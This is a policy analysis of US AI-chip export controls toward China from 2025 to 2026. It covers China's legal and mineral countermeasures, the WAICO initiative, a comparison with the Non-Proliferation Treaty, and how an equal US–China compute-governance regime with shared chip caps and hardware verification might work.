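For Chinese companies, the headquarters test now matters more than restrictions based on location, because it applies even when they use data centres owned by others. They can now apply for chips of the H200's class, but BIS decides whether they get them.

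### How often policy on China changed

Seven measures on chips and models between January 2025 and November 2026 changed China's position, in law or in practice:

| Date | Measure | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Diffusion Rule and companion rule | Tighter, though BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule |
| April 2025 | Stop to H20 sales | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule, with new guidance | Looser on model weights, tighter on Huawei chips and military AI |
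| July 2025 | Return of H20 sales | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser |
| June 2026 | Licences for two Anthropic models | Tighter, as for all foreigners |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule | Tighter for renting |

US policy changed direction twice in 22 months. It turned from tightening to loosening in July 2025 and back to tightening in June 2026, or in November if only measures aimed at China are counted. This count leaves out May 2025, when BIS loosened some controls and tightened others on the same day. Counting the May withdrawal and the May guidance as separate steps would bring the total to four changes of direction.

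## How has China responded?

American policy on chips for China changed direction at least twice between January 2025 and November 2026, but the Chinese government's objections to it hardly changed. The Commerce Ministry set them out on 13 January 2025, the day BIS announced the Diffusion Rule. According to *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025), an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, the ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security, expanding its "long-arm jurisdiction" and obstructing other countries' normal trade with China. Long-arm jurisdiction is the Chinese term for a state's claim to apply its law abroad, as the US does under the foreign direct product rule. The ministry also promised "necessary measures" but did not specify them.

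The Foreign Ministry presented China as one of many victims. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the next day that the US had chosen to "split the world into tiers" to deprive developing countries, including China, of their right to scientific progress (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*, 2025). BIS made a milder version of this complaint when it announced the rule's withdrawal four months later.

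The Commerce Ministry again invoked other countries' rights in May 2025, after BIS warned companies everywhere against using Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Shine's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*, it said Washington was depriving those countries of the right to develop advanced chips and AI. This was a strong argument against the Huawei guidance, because BIS was in effect telling a company in Malaysia whose chips it could safely buy. It was a weaker argument against denying chips to China itself, which the US did because of what the Chinese military might do with them. The two ministries said little about that concern beyond calling it a pretext.

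In June 2026, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson again accused the US of abusing export controls, Global Times reported. The ministry repeated the accusation on 17 November in response to the remote access rule. It also said the US had departed from an understanding between the two presidents, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times. Guo called the rule "economic coercion".

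The complaint about extraterritorial reach was strongest here, since the rule governs what a Malaysian company may rent to a Chinese one. Chen Hong, a professor at East China Normal University, told Global Times that the exemption for American companies showed a commercial motive. BIS could reply that it can supervise American companies more easily.

### The threat of legal liability

In its May 2025 statement, the Commerce Ministry warned that anyone who implemented or helped implement the American measures could be breaking Chinese law. A foreign company therefore risked American penalties if it used Huawei's chips and Chinese penalties if it refused to use them because of those measures.

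China had been building the legal basis for such threats since 2020. Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026), an alert by the law firm Jones Day, lists a blacklist of "unreliable" foreign companies, rules to block foreign laws, and a law against foreign sanctions. In 2026, the State Council, China's cabinet, added two decrees. Decree 834 lets the authorities investigate foreign companies that disrupt supplies to Chinese ones, and respond with trade restrictions, investment bans or visa suspensions. Decree 835 is about foreign laws that reach too far in China's view, and works roughly as follows:

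1. The Ministry of Justice assesses the foreign measure. It considers international law, how closely the foreign state is connected to the conduct it wants to regulate, and the harm to China.
2. If the ministry finds the measure improper, it can issue an order not to comply with it.
3. Companies that violate the order can end up on a Malicious Entity List and face fines, asset freezes or bans on data transfers.

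If the Malaysian data centre that rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese retailer ends the lease to satisfy BIS, Chinese officials could treat that as a disruption of supply. If it continues the lease without a licence, BIS could cut it off from future chips. Even the customer checks that BIS expects may be risky, because Decree 834 prohibits some supply-chain investigations inside China. Jones Day points out that the decrees leave key terms undefined, so companies cannot tell in advance which investigations are illegal.

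So far, companies seem to have taken the American threat more seriously. South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers after the November rule, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*. A company that needs Nvidia's chips has a lot to lose by defying BIS, but one that depends on Chinese customers or minerals might choose differently.

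### Rare earths, gallium and germanium

China could put much more pressure on Washington through its mineral exports. It dominates the supply of several minerals used in semiconductors and weapons, and supplies 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Its share of mined antimony is smaller, at 36 per cent.

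The main measures stood like this at the end of November 2026:

| Introduced | Chinese measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US, and stricter review of graphite | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of dual-use goods to American military users | In force |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earth elements | Not part of the suspension |
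| October 2025 | Much wider controls on rare earths, batteries and superhard materials | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

None of these measures was solely a response to the Diffusion Rule. The first ban came a month before the rule, and VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that it was widely seen as retaliation for earlier chip controls. China introduced the April 2025 licences during a tariff dispute.

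The Commerce Ministry announced the October controls on 9 October 2025 and suspended them on 7 November, after the two presidents agreed a trade truce. In return, Washington delayed its Affiliates Rule, which would have extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to foreign subsidiaries in which they held at least a 50% stake, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). On 9 November, China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026, after which the ban would return unless China acted first.

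On 24 November 2026, a week after threatening countermeasures over remote access, China's Commerce Ministry extended the suspension by two months before it expired. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that the ministry had already extended the pause on the October controls. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that ordinary licensing and the ban on supplying the American military still applied to the minerals.

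Beijing held back its strongest countermeasure when the US tightened its controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg in an article carried by NDTV that new rare-earth controls would destroy the truce, and that Beijing's priority was to stop further American restrictions. The short extensions preserve the threat, because China's controls will return if it does nothing.

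### Where China's controls resemble American ones

The October 2025 controls had many of the features that China objects to in American law. Announcement 61 covered goods that foreign companies made and sold outside China. Mondaq's *产品与技术监管"双管齐下"，中国稀土出口管制新规发布* (2025), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that such goods would have needed a Chinese licence if the maker had used Chinese technology for mining, refining or recycling rare earths or for making magnets, or if listed Chinese materials made up at least 0.1 per cent of the product's value. A German company selling $10,000 worth of listed magnets to a French customer would have needed Beijing's permission if they contained $10 worth of those materials. The usual American threshold for foreign goods with controlled American content is 25 per cent, although it is zero for some advanced products.

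| | American controls | China's October 2025 controls |
|---|---|---|
| Goods made abroad | Covered if made with listed American technology, software or equipment | Covered if made with Chinese rare-earth technology, or with enough Chinese material |
| Ownership | Refusal for most companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they operate | Refusal in principle for companies at least half owned by a listed company |
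| Military users | Barred even from chips that Chinese civilian companies can apply for | Refusal in principle, in any country |
| Advanced chips and AI | Case-by-case review or presumed denial, depending on the chip | Case-by-case review of rare earths for advanced chipmaking or AI with potential military uses |
| Help from citizens | Americans may need a licence to help train some models for Chinese companies | Chinese citizens need permission to help foreign rare-earth producers |
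| Customer checks | Exporters must investigate warning signs | Sellers must pass a compliance notice to the next buyer |

The review of chipmaking would have covered production of logic chips at 14 nanometres or below and memory chips with 256 or more layers. Any factory making chips for frontier AI falls within the 14-nanometre limit. According to the commentary, rare earths are not a direct raw material for chips but are hard to replace in some chipmaking processes and equipment.

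The commentary argues that the two systems are fundamentally different. It counts 82 names on China's control list, against nearly 3,400 on the US Entity List, and notes that China had never before used its power over foreign-made goods. China had used its powers less often, but the powers are similar, and a threshold of 0.1 per cent is not cautious. A better point in China's favour is that the controls exempted exports for medical emergencies and disaster relief, requiring only a report within ten days of export.

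China has since claimed a more general right to apply its law abroad. Article 4 of Decree 835 allows it to exercise jurisdiction over conduct with an "appropriate connection" to China, which Jones Day reads as the clearest sign yet that Beijing is building its own long-arm jurisdiction. The decree's stated purpose is to counter foreign sanctions, so Chinese officials can present it as self-defence, though this would make little practical difference to a company caught between Chinese and foreign rules.

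China even uses the language of nonproliferation against the United States. On 5 August 2026, the Commerce Ministry introduced strict case-by-case review for exports of drones, drone parts and related technology to the US, citing national security and "international obligations such as non-proliferation". Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) presents the review as one of several retaliatory measures, which suggests that proliferation was not the main concern. American officials had mixed security and commercial aims in much the same way in the Diffusion Rule.

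### From the UN to a new organisation

China objected to export controls before its dispute with Washington over AI. In December 2021, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by China, "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security". It urged states to cooperate on technology for peaceful purposes and to drop restrictions that conflicted with their treaty obligations. China was objecting to groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which mainly Western suppliers coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. The United States and most of its allies voted against the resolution. But China belongs to one such group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 2004 it applied unsuccessfully to join a similar one for missiles.

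China won support more easily when it talked about helping countries use AI. In 2023, President Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for respect for national sovereignty and for AI to serve as a global public good. The UN General Assembly later adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries. In July 2025, the organisers of the World AI Conference in Shanghai released a non-binding Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Fudan University (2026) lists among the conference's main results.

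At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a permanent body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025* (2025), Chinese officials called it a "useful supplement" to the UN and stressed that members could develop AI to suit their own circumstances. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, although WAICO is independent of the UN. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that he said AI could not be governed by a handful of countries or companies.

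By November there were 38 founding members. China was the first of them to approve the agreement domestically, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational. It will have a council to take decisions and a secretariat to carry them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists its priorities:

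- help developing countries to build AI capacity through training, joint research and access to services;
- match suppliers of AI with countries that want it, and encourage open-source development;
- support the UN's work on AI governance.

The founding agreement mentions safe AI, but none of these priorities would require a member to withhold a dangerous model or a large cluster of chips from anyone. In its present form, the organisation is a way to spread AI, which is roughly the opposite of what a nonproliferation regime does.

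SESEC's August 2026 list of the organisation's 37 members includes Russia, Iran, Cuba and many countries from the Diffusion Rule's second tier, but none of the 18 partners in the rule's first tier. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, three of the five countries that BIS singled out in November, are also members. These countries still buy American chips, so membership does not mean they have taken China's side. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, and leaves open whether they will shape the organisation's standards or adopt Chinese ones. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, writes more directly about Beijing's ambition to lead global AI standards.

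China has invited the United States to join Waico. Its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wrote in November 2026 that the two countries could compete and cooperate as leading powers in AI, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. In January 2025, Guo had instead counted China among the developing countries that America was holding back. China has good reasons to claim both roles, since it can seek support from governments that resent American controls as a fellow developing country and ask Washington for equal treatment as a leading power. Xi had listed treating each other as equals among the lessons of the previous four years when he met President Biden in Peru. But China is asking the United States to join an organisation based in Shanghai under an agreement that China proposed, rather than offering to write one together.

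### Chinese chips and open models as alternatives

Chinese commentators have been confident that China can manage without American chips. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Global Times in January 2025 that Chinese telecom operators and some computing centres already used domestic chips almost exclusively. These may have been easy cases, because running existing applications is less demanding than training a frontier model.

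By contrast, the Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that remote access and smuggling together provided 46 per cent of China's AI computing power. If so, Chinese developers were still relying heavily on foreign chips, and China is unlikely to have many of its best chips to spare for export, though it might still sell some to win customers. Chen Hong accepted that American restrictions raised the cost of training AI in China, but denied that they could stop its progress. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* also shows that Beijing took the loss of rented chips seriously enough to risk a dispute just before a presidential summit.

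China is better placed to supply models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights of some of their strongest models, and foreign users need no American licence to download them. But users still need computing power. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an example of a release that is of little use until the recipient has the means to run it.

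Commey's paper is a theoretical model of what happens when a developer withholds a powerful AI system. Withholding delays a user only until that user finds an adequate substitute, which might come from its own research, theft, or a rival's release. Commey assumes that each route has a constant chance of succeeding, expressed as a rate per year. If the routes are independent, their rates add up:

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + …

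The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that the user still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt).

Suppose a Brazilian company would take five years on average to develop a substitute itself, a rate of 0.2 a year. If Chinese developers also release suitable open models at a rate of one a year, the combined rate is 1.2 a year and the average wait falls to ten months. The chance that the company still has no substitute after a year drops from 82 per cent to 30 per cent. These rates are invented for illustration, and Commey's are also assumptions, but the example shows how one country's releases can undo much of the effect of another's restrictions.

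The model also gives some support to the Chinese complaint about developing countries. A large state can seek a substitute in several ways at once, including its own research and espionage, while a hospital or a small company may have no way to get one. Withholding an AI model could therefore delay the hospital longer than the state the US is worried about. Commey does not conclude that developers should publish everything, because publication also helps criminals who would never have found a substitute, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

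Commey's model treats the rates as constant, but the Chinese government could order its developers to stop publishing, which would close that route for every foreign user at once. It already wrote a similar restriction into Announcement 62 of October 2025, now on hold, under which anyone who published controlled rare-earth technology without permission could face fines or have to suspend business.

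## What would equal status for China require of such a regime?

Chinese officials ask Washington to treat their country as an equal, but a regime could do that in some respects and not in others. Equality has at least five parts, each of which someone could check against the text of an agreement and the way states apply it:

1. China helps to write the rules, and nobody can change them without its consent.
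2. The rules recognise China as a legitimate holder of frontier AI, whatever Washington thinks of its government.
3. Limits, reports and inspections apply to American data centres as they do to Chinese ones.
4. China has an equal share in choosing inspectors, reading their findings and deciding what to do about a breach.
5. Chinese companies can buy controlled chips and equipment on the same terms as American ones.

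### What the Soviet Union had

The Soviet Union was a full author of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It and the United States agreed in 1961 to set up the negotiating forum, the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, according to the U.S. Department of State, and they chaired it together. For about three years Moscow refused to agree to a treaty because Washington was considering a multilateral force, a plan to share nuclear weapons within NATO that might have given West Germany some control over them. Washington could not proceed with a treaty until it decided to drop the plan, which most European governments also opposed, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified documents.

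The co-chairmen then worked out the main provisions in private. They began in autumn 1966 and had tentatively agreed on the basic bans by the end of the year, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Washington told its allies that the treaty would still let it station American-controlled weapons on their territory. It showed these answers to Moscow, which did not challenge them.

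On 10 August 1967, an American official noted in *Memorandum of Conversations* (1967) that the Soviets would present the draft jointly if Washington accepted two or three changes. One change was to the amendment clause, where Moscow preferred a version that required the nuclear powers' approval. The final treaty gives every nuclear-weapon state that has joined it a veto over amendments. Two weeks after the official's note, the superpowers submitted separate but identical texts, with the article on inspections still missing. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* describes the American co-chairman going through the loopholes in the Soviet draft of that article. A joint text followed in March 1968.

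The Soviet Union's recognition as a nuclear power was never in doubt, since it had tested a bomb in 1949. Johnson (1967), announcing the text in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, took the five existing nuclear powers as given and asked only whether nations would stop the situation getting worse. China gained the same recognition without attending the talks, so a state can be a recognised nuclear power without helping to write the treaty.

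The superpowers also had the same obligations. Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in UNODA's official text, forbids each nuclear-weapon state to transfer the weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". None of the five nuclear-weapon states had to accept inspections. In December 1967, the United States offered to open its civilian nuclear facilities to inspectors to reassure states that feared a commercial disadvantage, and Britain did the same. The Soviet Union's inspection agreement took effect only in 1985.

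The two superpowers had equal status partly because both were exempt from inspection. The same arrangement could work for AI if the regime only kept the technology from spreading to other countries. If it also limited what the leading countries could train, each would want to inspect the other, which an exemption would prevent.

The Soviet Union had a smaller but important part in enforcement. It insisted that all non-nuclear members accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, including the NATO countries that already had a European inspection system. A compromise let those countries negotiate with the agency as a group. Neither superpower ran the inspections, but the Soviet Union could veto penalties in the UN Security Council.

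Western governments restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War. This did not undermine its position in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it built its own bombs and reactors. China depends much more on foreign chips than the Soviet Union did on foreign nuclear technology, so it would have more reason to make access to chips a condition of joining.

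Equality between the superpowers also did not extend to other countries. Italian officials complained about the "second-class status" of non-nuclear states, much as BIS later complained on behalf of countries in the Diffusion Rule's second tier. Other governments got changes to the treaty, including the article on disarmament, and the version that went to the UN in May 1968 was the seventh. China and the United States would probably have to make similar concessions to get other countries to accept a joint AI regime.

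### Why the superpowers worked together

People usually explain the Non-Proliferation Treaty either as a bargain, in which most states gave up the bomb for benefits, or as a cartel, in which the superpowers forced others to go without it. Coe and Vaynman (2015) combine the two explanations in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. They argue that most states complied willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers. A few states wanted the bomb anyway, and the superpowers had to coerce them. This was feasible only because there were so few such states, and it worked only if both superpowers took part.

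Both superpowers had already found that nuclear allies were hard to manage. France broke with American policy in NATO after it got the bomb. Selezneva (2025) recounts in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* that Moscow had promised to help China acquire nuclear weapons. Moscow then quarrelled with China.

In a review forum by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), Coe explained why the United States and the Soviet Union each gained from cooperation. If the United States let its friends have nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would do the same. The new weapons would roughly offset each other, but each superpower would lose influence over the countries that got them.

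Some invented numbers make the argument easier to follow. Suppose that arming a friend gives a superpower a military advantage worth 2, costs its rival 2, and costs the superpower 1 in lost influence:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Neither arms a friend | 0 | 0 |
| Only the United States does | +1 | −2 |
| Only the Soviet Union does | −2 | +1 |
| Both do | −1 | −1 |

Each superpower would like to be the only one to arm a friend. But once one has done so, the other does better by following, because a payoff of −1 is better than −2. If both foresee this, they are better off agreeing that neither will arm a friend, provided each can find out when the other cheats.

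The Soviet Union also had a more specific reason: it wanted to keep West Germany from getting the bomb. Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who wrote alongside Maddux and Macdonald (2017) in *Article Review Forum 68*, thinks this mattered more than Moscow's trouble with China. He also argues that the superpowers cooperated mainly because each had become able to destroy the other, and that the treaty resulted partly from their wish to stabilise the Cold War.

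Nuti also objects that the cooperation was selective. Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test, partly because a nuclear India might help to balance China. Washington tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, but when it failed, it settled for asking them not to test or declare their weapons. These cases do not refute Coe and Vaynman, who needed only to show that both superpowers usually opposed new nuclear states, but they suggest that a joint AI regime would make exceptions for useful partners.

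It is hard to say how much the cooperation achieved. American intelligence warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 countries had reasons to get the bomb, and the National Security Archive counts only five that got it after the treaty. Using data on how the superpowers treated states that stayed outside the treaty or broke it, Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation. Other scholars give more weight to domestic politics in the countries that held back.

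Julia Macdonald, another contributor to the forum, asked whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union had. Nuclear weapons make an ally more independent, but AI chips may have the opposite effect, because buyers have to come back for software, repairs and newer models. The United States and China can therefore gain influence as well as money by selling chips, and each has a reason to sell more than the other.

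The argument works better for model weights. A country or terrorist group that has a copy of a powerful model's weights and enough chips to run it doesn't need the developer's permission, even if the copy was stolen. Both powers could lose from that. But China has so far let its companies publish some of their best models, which suggests it sees more to gain than to fear from spreading them.

### What the existing proposals offer China

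The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that thinks superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, has made the proposal that comes closest to full equality. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop dangerous AI development. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights, and monitor clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s.

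MIRI's draft agreement would turn chip controls into a system for counting chips in both countries, so the American government would have to accept monitoring in the United States. The government would also have less reason to refuse China chips, since a Chinese company could not lawfully use them for a larger training run than an American company could. But MIRI says the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

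In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely more on threats. They argue that if one power tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals could sabotage the project, for example by a cyberattack, and they call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". They also think the United States and China share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. They propose keeping export controls, enforcing them more strictly and tracking advanced chips much as governments track nuclear material. China would have equal power to do damage but no say in who got an American export licence.

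Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a regime led by the United States and its allies. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and prevent non-members from undercutting these commitments. The plan relies on the allies' hold over the chip supply chain, so existing controls would have to stay in place as leverage. If China joined, it would enter a regime that others had founded.

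Haydn Belfield, who called the chip controls a de facto nonproliferation regime, has proposed an international AI agency and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). A treaty on that model could recognise China as a holder. But Belfield also wants a partnership led by the United States and its allies to develop frontier AI, which would leave China outside the most important project.

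*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Diffusion Rule and proposes enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors the chip. The processor could prove to a foreign government that a training run had stayed below a limit, without revealing the model. It could also block forbidden work. Any change to the processor's rules would need the signatures of several key states, so the United States could not rewrite them alone.

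Petrie and colleagues imagine governments first requiring such hardware in places like the rule's approved data centres in second-tier countries. Export controls would then create a market for the equipment that a joint regime would later need. After a serious AI incident, the major powers might extend the requirement to their own data centres. Foreign experts would review the designs and take sample parts apart, and an international body would register powerful chips and monitor the factories.

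They also estimated when the powers would keep such an agreement. It should hold if a country that broke it had at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, if racing carried at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and if winning was no more than about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. A simplified calculation shows how these numbers fit together. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0, then breaking it is worth

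0.90 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

which is about the same as keeping it. If inspectors detected cheating sooner and cut the chance of winning to 50 per cent, breaking the agreement would be worth only 0.68. A government that thought victory was worth three times as much as the status quo would still cheat, since the answer would then be 1.35.

The next table compares the proposals with the Soviet position and with China's under the Diffusion Rule. Some entries are judgements, because the proposals leave details open.

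| | Writes the rules | Recognised holder | Same obligations | Shares enforcement | Access to chips or other controlled goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| China, Diffusion Rule | No | No | No | No | No |
| China, MIRI's draft | Yes | Yes, within a common limit | Yes | Yes | Possible at monitored sites |
| China, *Superintelligence Strategy* | No | In practice, by deterrence | No | Only by its own threats | No |
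| China, *Chips for Peace* | No | Only as a member | Only as a member | Only as a member | Only as a member |
| China, flexible hardware guarantees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not settled |

### Which parts of the Diffusion Rule could two equals run?

The country lists would have to be dropped, because China would be unlikely to help enforce a ranking that put it in the refused group. Coe made the same point about nuclear weapons in the forum by Saunders and colleagues, arguing that the Soviet Union would not have colluded in a policy that let only America's friends have them. China would also object to refusing Russia, which is also on the arms embargo list.

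As equal suppliers, the United States and China could instead recognise holders by what they had achieved before a fixed date, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. The test might be whether a country's companies had trained a model above a certain size, and both countries could pass it. All other countries would start on the same terms and could earn better ones by accepting safeguards.

America's allies would formally lose their privileges but might keep some of them in practice. The nuclear treaty let the United States station weapons in allied countries as long as it kept control of them. Similarly, an American company could run frontier models in its own data centre in Germany without transferring them to a German company. China could do the same in a friendly country.

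National caps could remain if sales by both suppliers counted towards them. The two governments would need a common measure of computing power, and TPP would work, since it doesn't depend on who made the chip. They would also need a shared register of sales.

Equal status for China would make the small-order exception harder to enforce, because a buyer could get the yearly allowance of 1,700 H100s from both the United States and China if the two countries did not compare records. The two governments could halve the allowance, or they could share customer lists, which neither country's companies would like. They could also rely on hardware that stops buyers from combining chips from small orders into a large cluster, if engineers can make it secure enough.

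Approved data centres would be easier to keep, because Chinese and American officials could both want guards, chip counts and protection against the theft of model weights. But they would have to remove the conditions that treated China as the threat, such as the ban on depending on Huawei equipment and the extra checks on people who had worked for Chinese companies. A neutral version of the Huawei ban would apply to any supplier whose equipment might give a foreign government secret access. Inspectors acceptable to both sides would replace auditors who answered to BIS.

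Such inspectors would have to use simple methods at first. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and found that the ones a treaty needed most were the least developed. Cloud companies already have billing records, and power meters can reveal a large cluster. One classifier recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to hide what they are doing. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so they would not be ready before the early 2030s.

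The control on weights would need the biggest change in purpose. As an equal, China would not accept BIS's authority over models trained in China. The two countries could replace the control with a mutual promise, like the one in Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, not to transfer the weights of their most dangerous models to anyone.

That promise would mean little if companies in either country could still publish such weights. As equals, both countries would therefore have to drop the Diffusion Rule's exemption for published models, at least above some level of danger. China would give up more, because open models are a large part of what it offers developing countries, many of which have little else to rely on. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that only 30 countries host public cloud regions with the graphics processors that AI needs.

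Gomes also argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards smuggled chips and unmonitored services. He would allow weights to circulate widely and put the safeguards in the hardware. Petrie and colleagues describe a middle course, in which developers encrypt the weights so that they run only on approved devices. A Brazilian hospital could then use a powerful Chinese model privately on its own machines but could not remove the model's safeguards or share the model. China might accept this arrangement, although it also depends on hardware that does not yet exist.

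The foreign direct product rule is the part least compatible with two equal suppliers, because BIS uses it against Huawei's best AI chips. Washington would have to give up its claim over chips China makes for the regime's approved buyers. China would have to give up using its rare-earth controls to block chips the regime had approved.

If the United States and China both kept their claims, a chip made in Taiwan with American tools and Chinese minerals could need permission from both governments. The simplest solution would be for each to accept the other's licence. Taiwan's factories would still pose a problem, because Beijing would not sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency has already got round a similar problem by inspecting Taiwan's nuclear facilities without recognising Taiwan as a state.

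Finally, BIS could revoke a data centre's status by itself. If the United States and China shared that power equally, each could protect its friends by refusing to agree to a revocation. They could let either side suspend a buyer for a short time, say 60 days, and require both to agree on anything longer. Each would remain free to stop selling its own chips.

Enforcing the rules through hardware would not remove this problem. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could be designed to stop working unless they receive an approved update every three months or so. If every update needed signatures from both China and the United States, either country could shut down data centres around the world by refusing to sign. If unsigned updates instead left the chips running under the old rules, either country could block any new restriction. The second arrangement is probably safer for chip users,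 but it would make the regime slow to respond to new dangers.

### A cap of 50,000 chips with two suppliers

Suppose, as a hypothetical, that the United States limits Brazil to 50,000 H100s, and that China sells Brazil another 30,000 chips of the same power. The result depends on whether the Chinese sales count:

| | Only American sales count | Both countries' sales count |
|---|---|---|
| American chips | 50,000 | 20,000 |
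| Chinese chips | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Brazil's total | 80,000 | 50,000 |
| Position against the cap | 60 per cent over | At the cap |

If only American sales count, Washington can't fix the problem alone. It could cut American sales to 20,000, which would bring the total back to 50,000 and cost American companies about $700 million at the H100 price that Anthropic used. But China could then sell Brazil 30,000 more, which would return the total to 80,000.

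If American and Chinese sales both count toward Brazil's cap of 50,000 chips, the two countries have to decide how to divide it. They could take half each, but that would force Brazil to buy 25,000 chips from each supplier even if it preferred one. They could allocate sales first come, first served, but then both would hurry to fill the cap. Letting Brazil choose seems fairest, although American companies would probably win most orders while their chips were better, and China might ask for a guaranteed share.

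The 30,000 Chinese chips might also be weaker. If each had half the TPP of an H100, they would count as 15,000 H100s, and American companies could sell 35,000. Brazil would then have 65,000 chips with the computing power of 50,000 H100s. Each government would want to test samples of the other's chips, because a supplier could sell more chips by understating their performance.

The register would have to work quickly. If 10,000 places remained and each government approved a separate order for 10,000 on the same day, Brazil would end up with 60,000, which is 10,000 over its cap. Officials could prevent this by reserving places when an application arrived and releasing them if the application was refused.

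A supplier might also hide some of its sales. Suppose China sold Brazil 30,000 H100-equivalent chips but reported only 10,000. The register would show that Brazil could still receive 40,000, American companies would supply them, and Brazil would have 70,000. Inspectors who counted the chips in Brazil's data centres could discover the extra 20,000, and serial numbers might show who had made them. For China to have equal status, its inspectors would need to be able to check American sales in the same way.

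## Do US controls on China make a jointly led regime harder to reach?

The United States and China would need some trust to count each other's chip sales, and the United States currently bars the sale of its best chips to China. Critics of these controls think they make a joint regime harder to reach. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has argued almost the opposite, that China is willing to talk because America is ahead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks Washington can restrict China and negotiate with it at the same time. The two presidents met three times between May and November 2026 while the controls were in force, so there is now some evidence for judging these arguments.

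### Would China help to police others?

Most of the work in a nonproliferation regime is keeping the technology from third parties. If China helped lead one for AI, it would have to turn away some of its own companies' customers, break up smuggling rings and tell Washington what it knew about suspicious buyers. Critics doubt that any government would do this for a system that treats it as the main threat. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun came close to this argument in September 2026, when he said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

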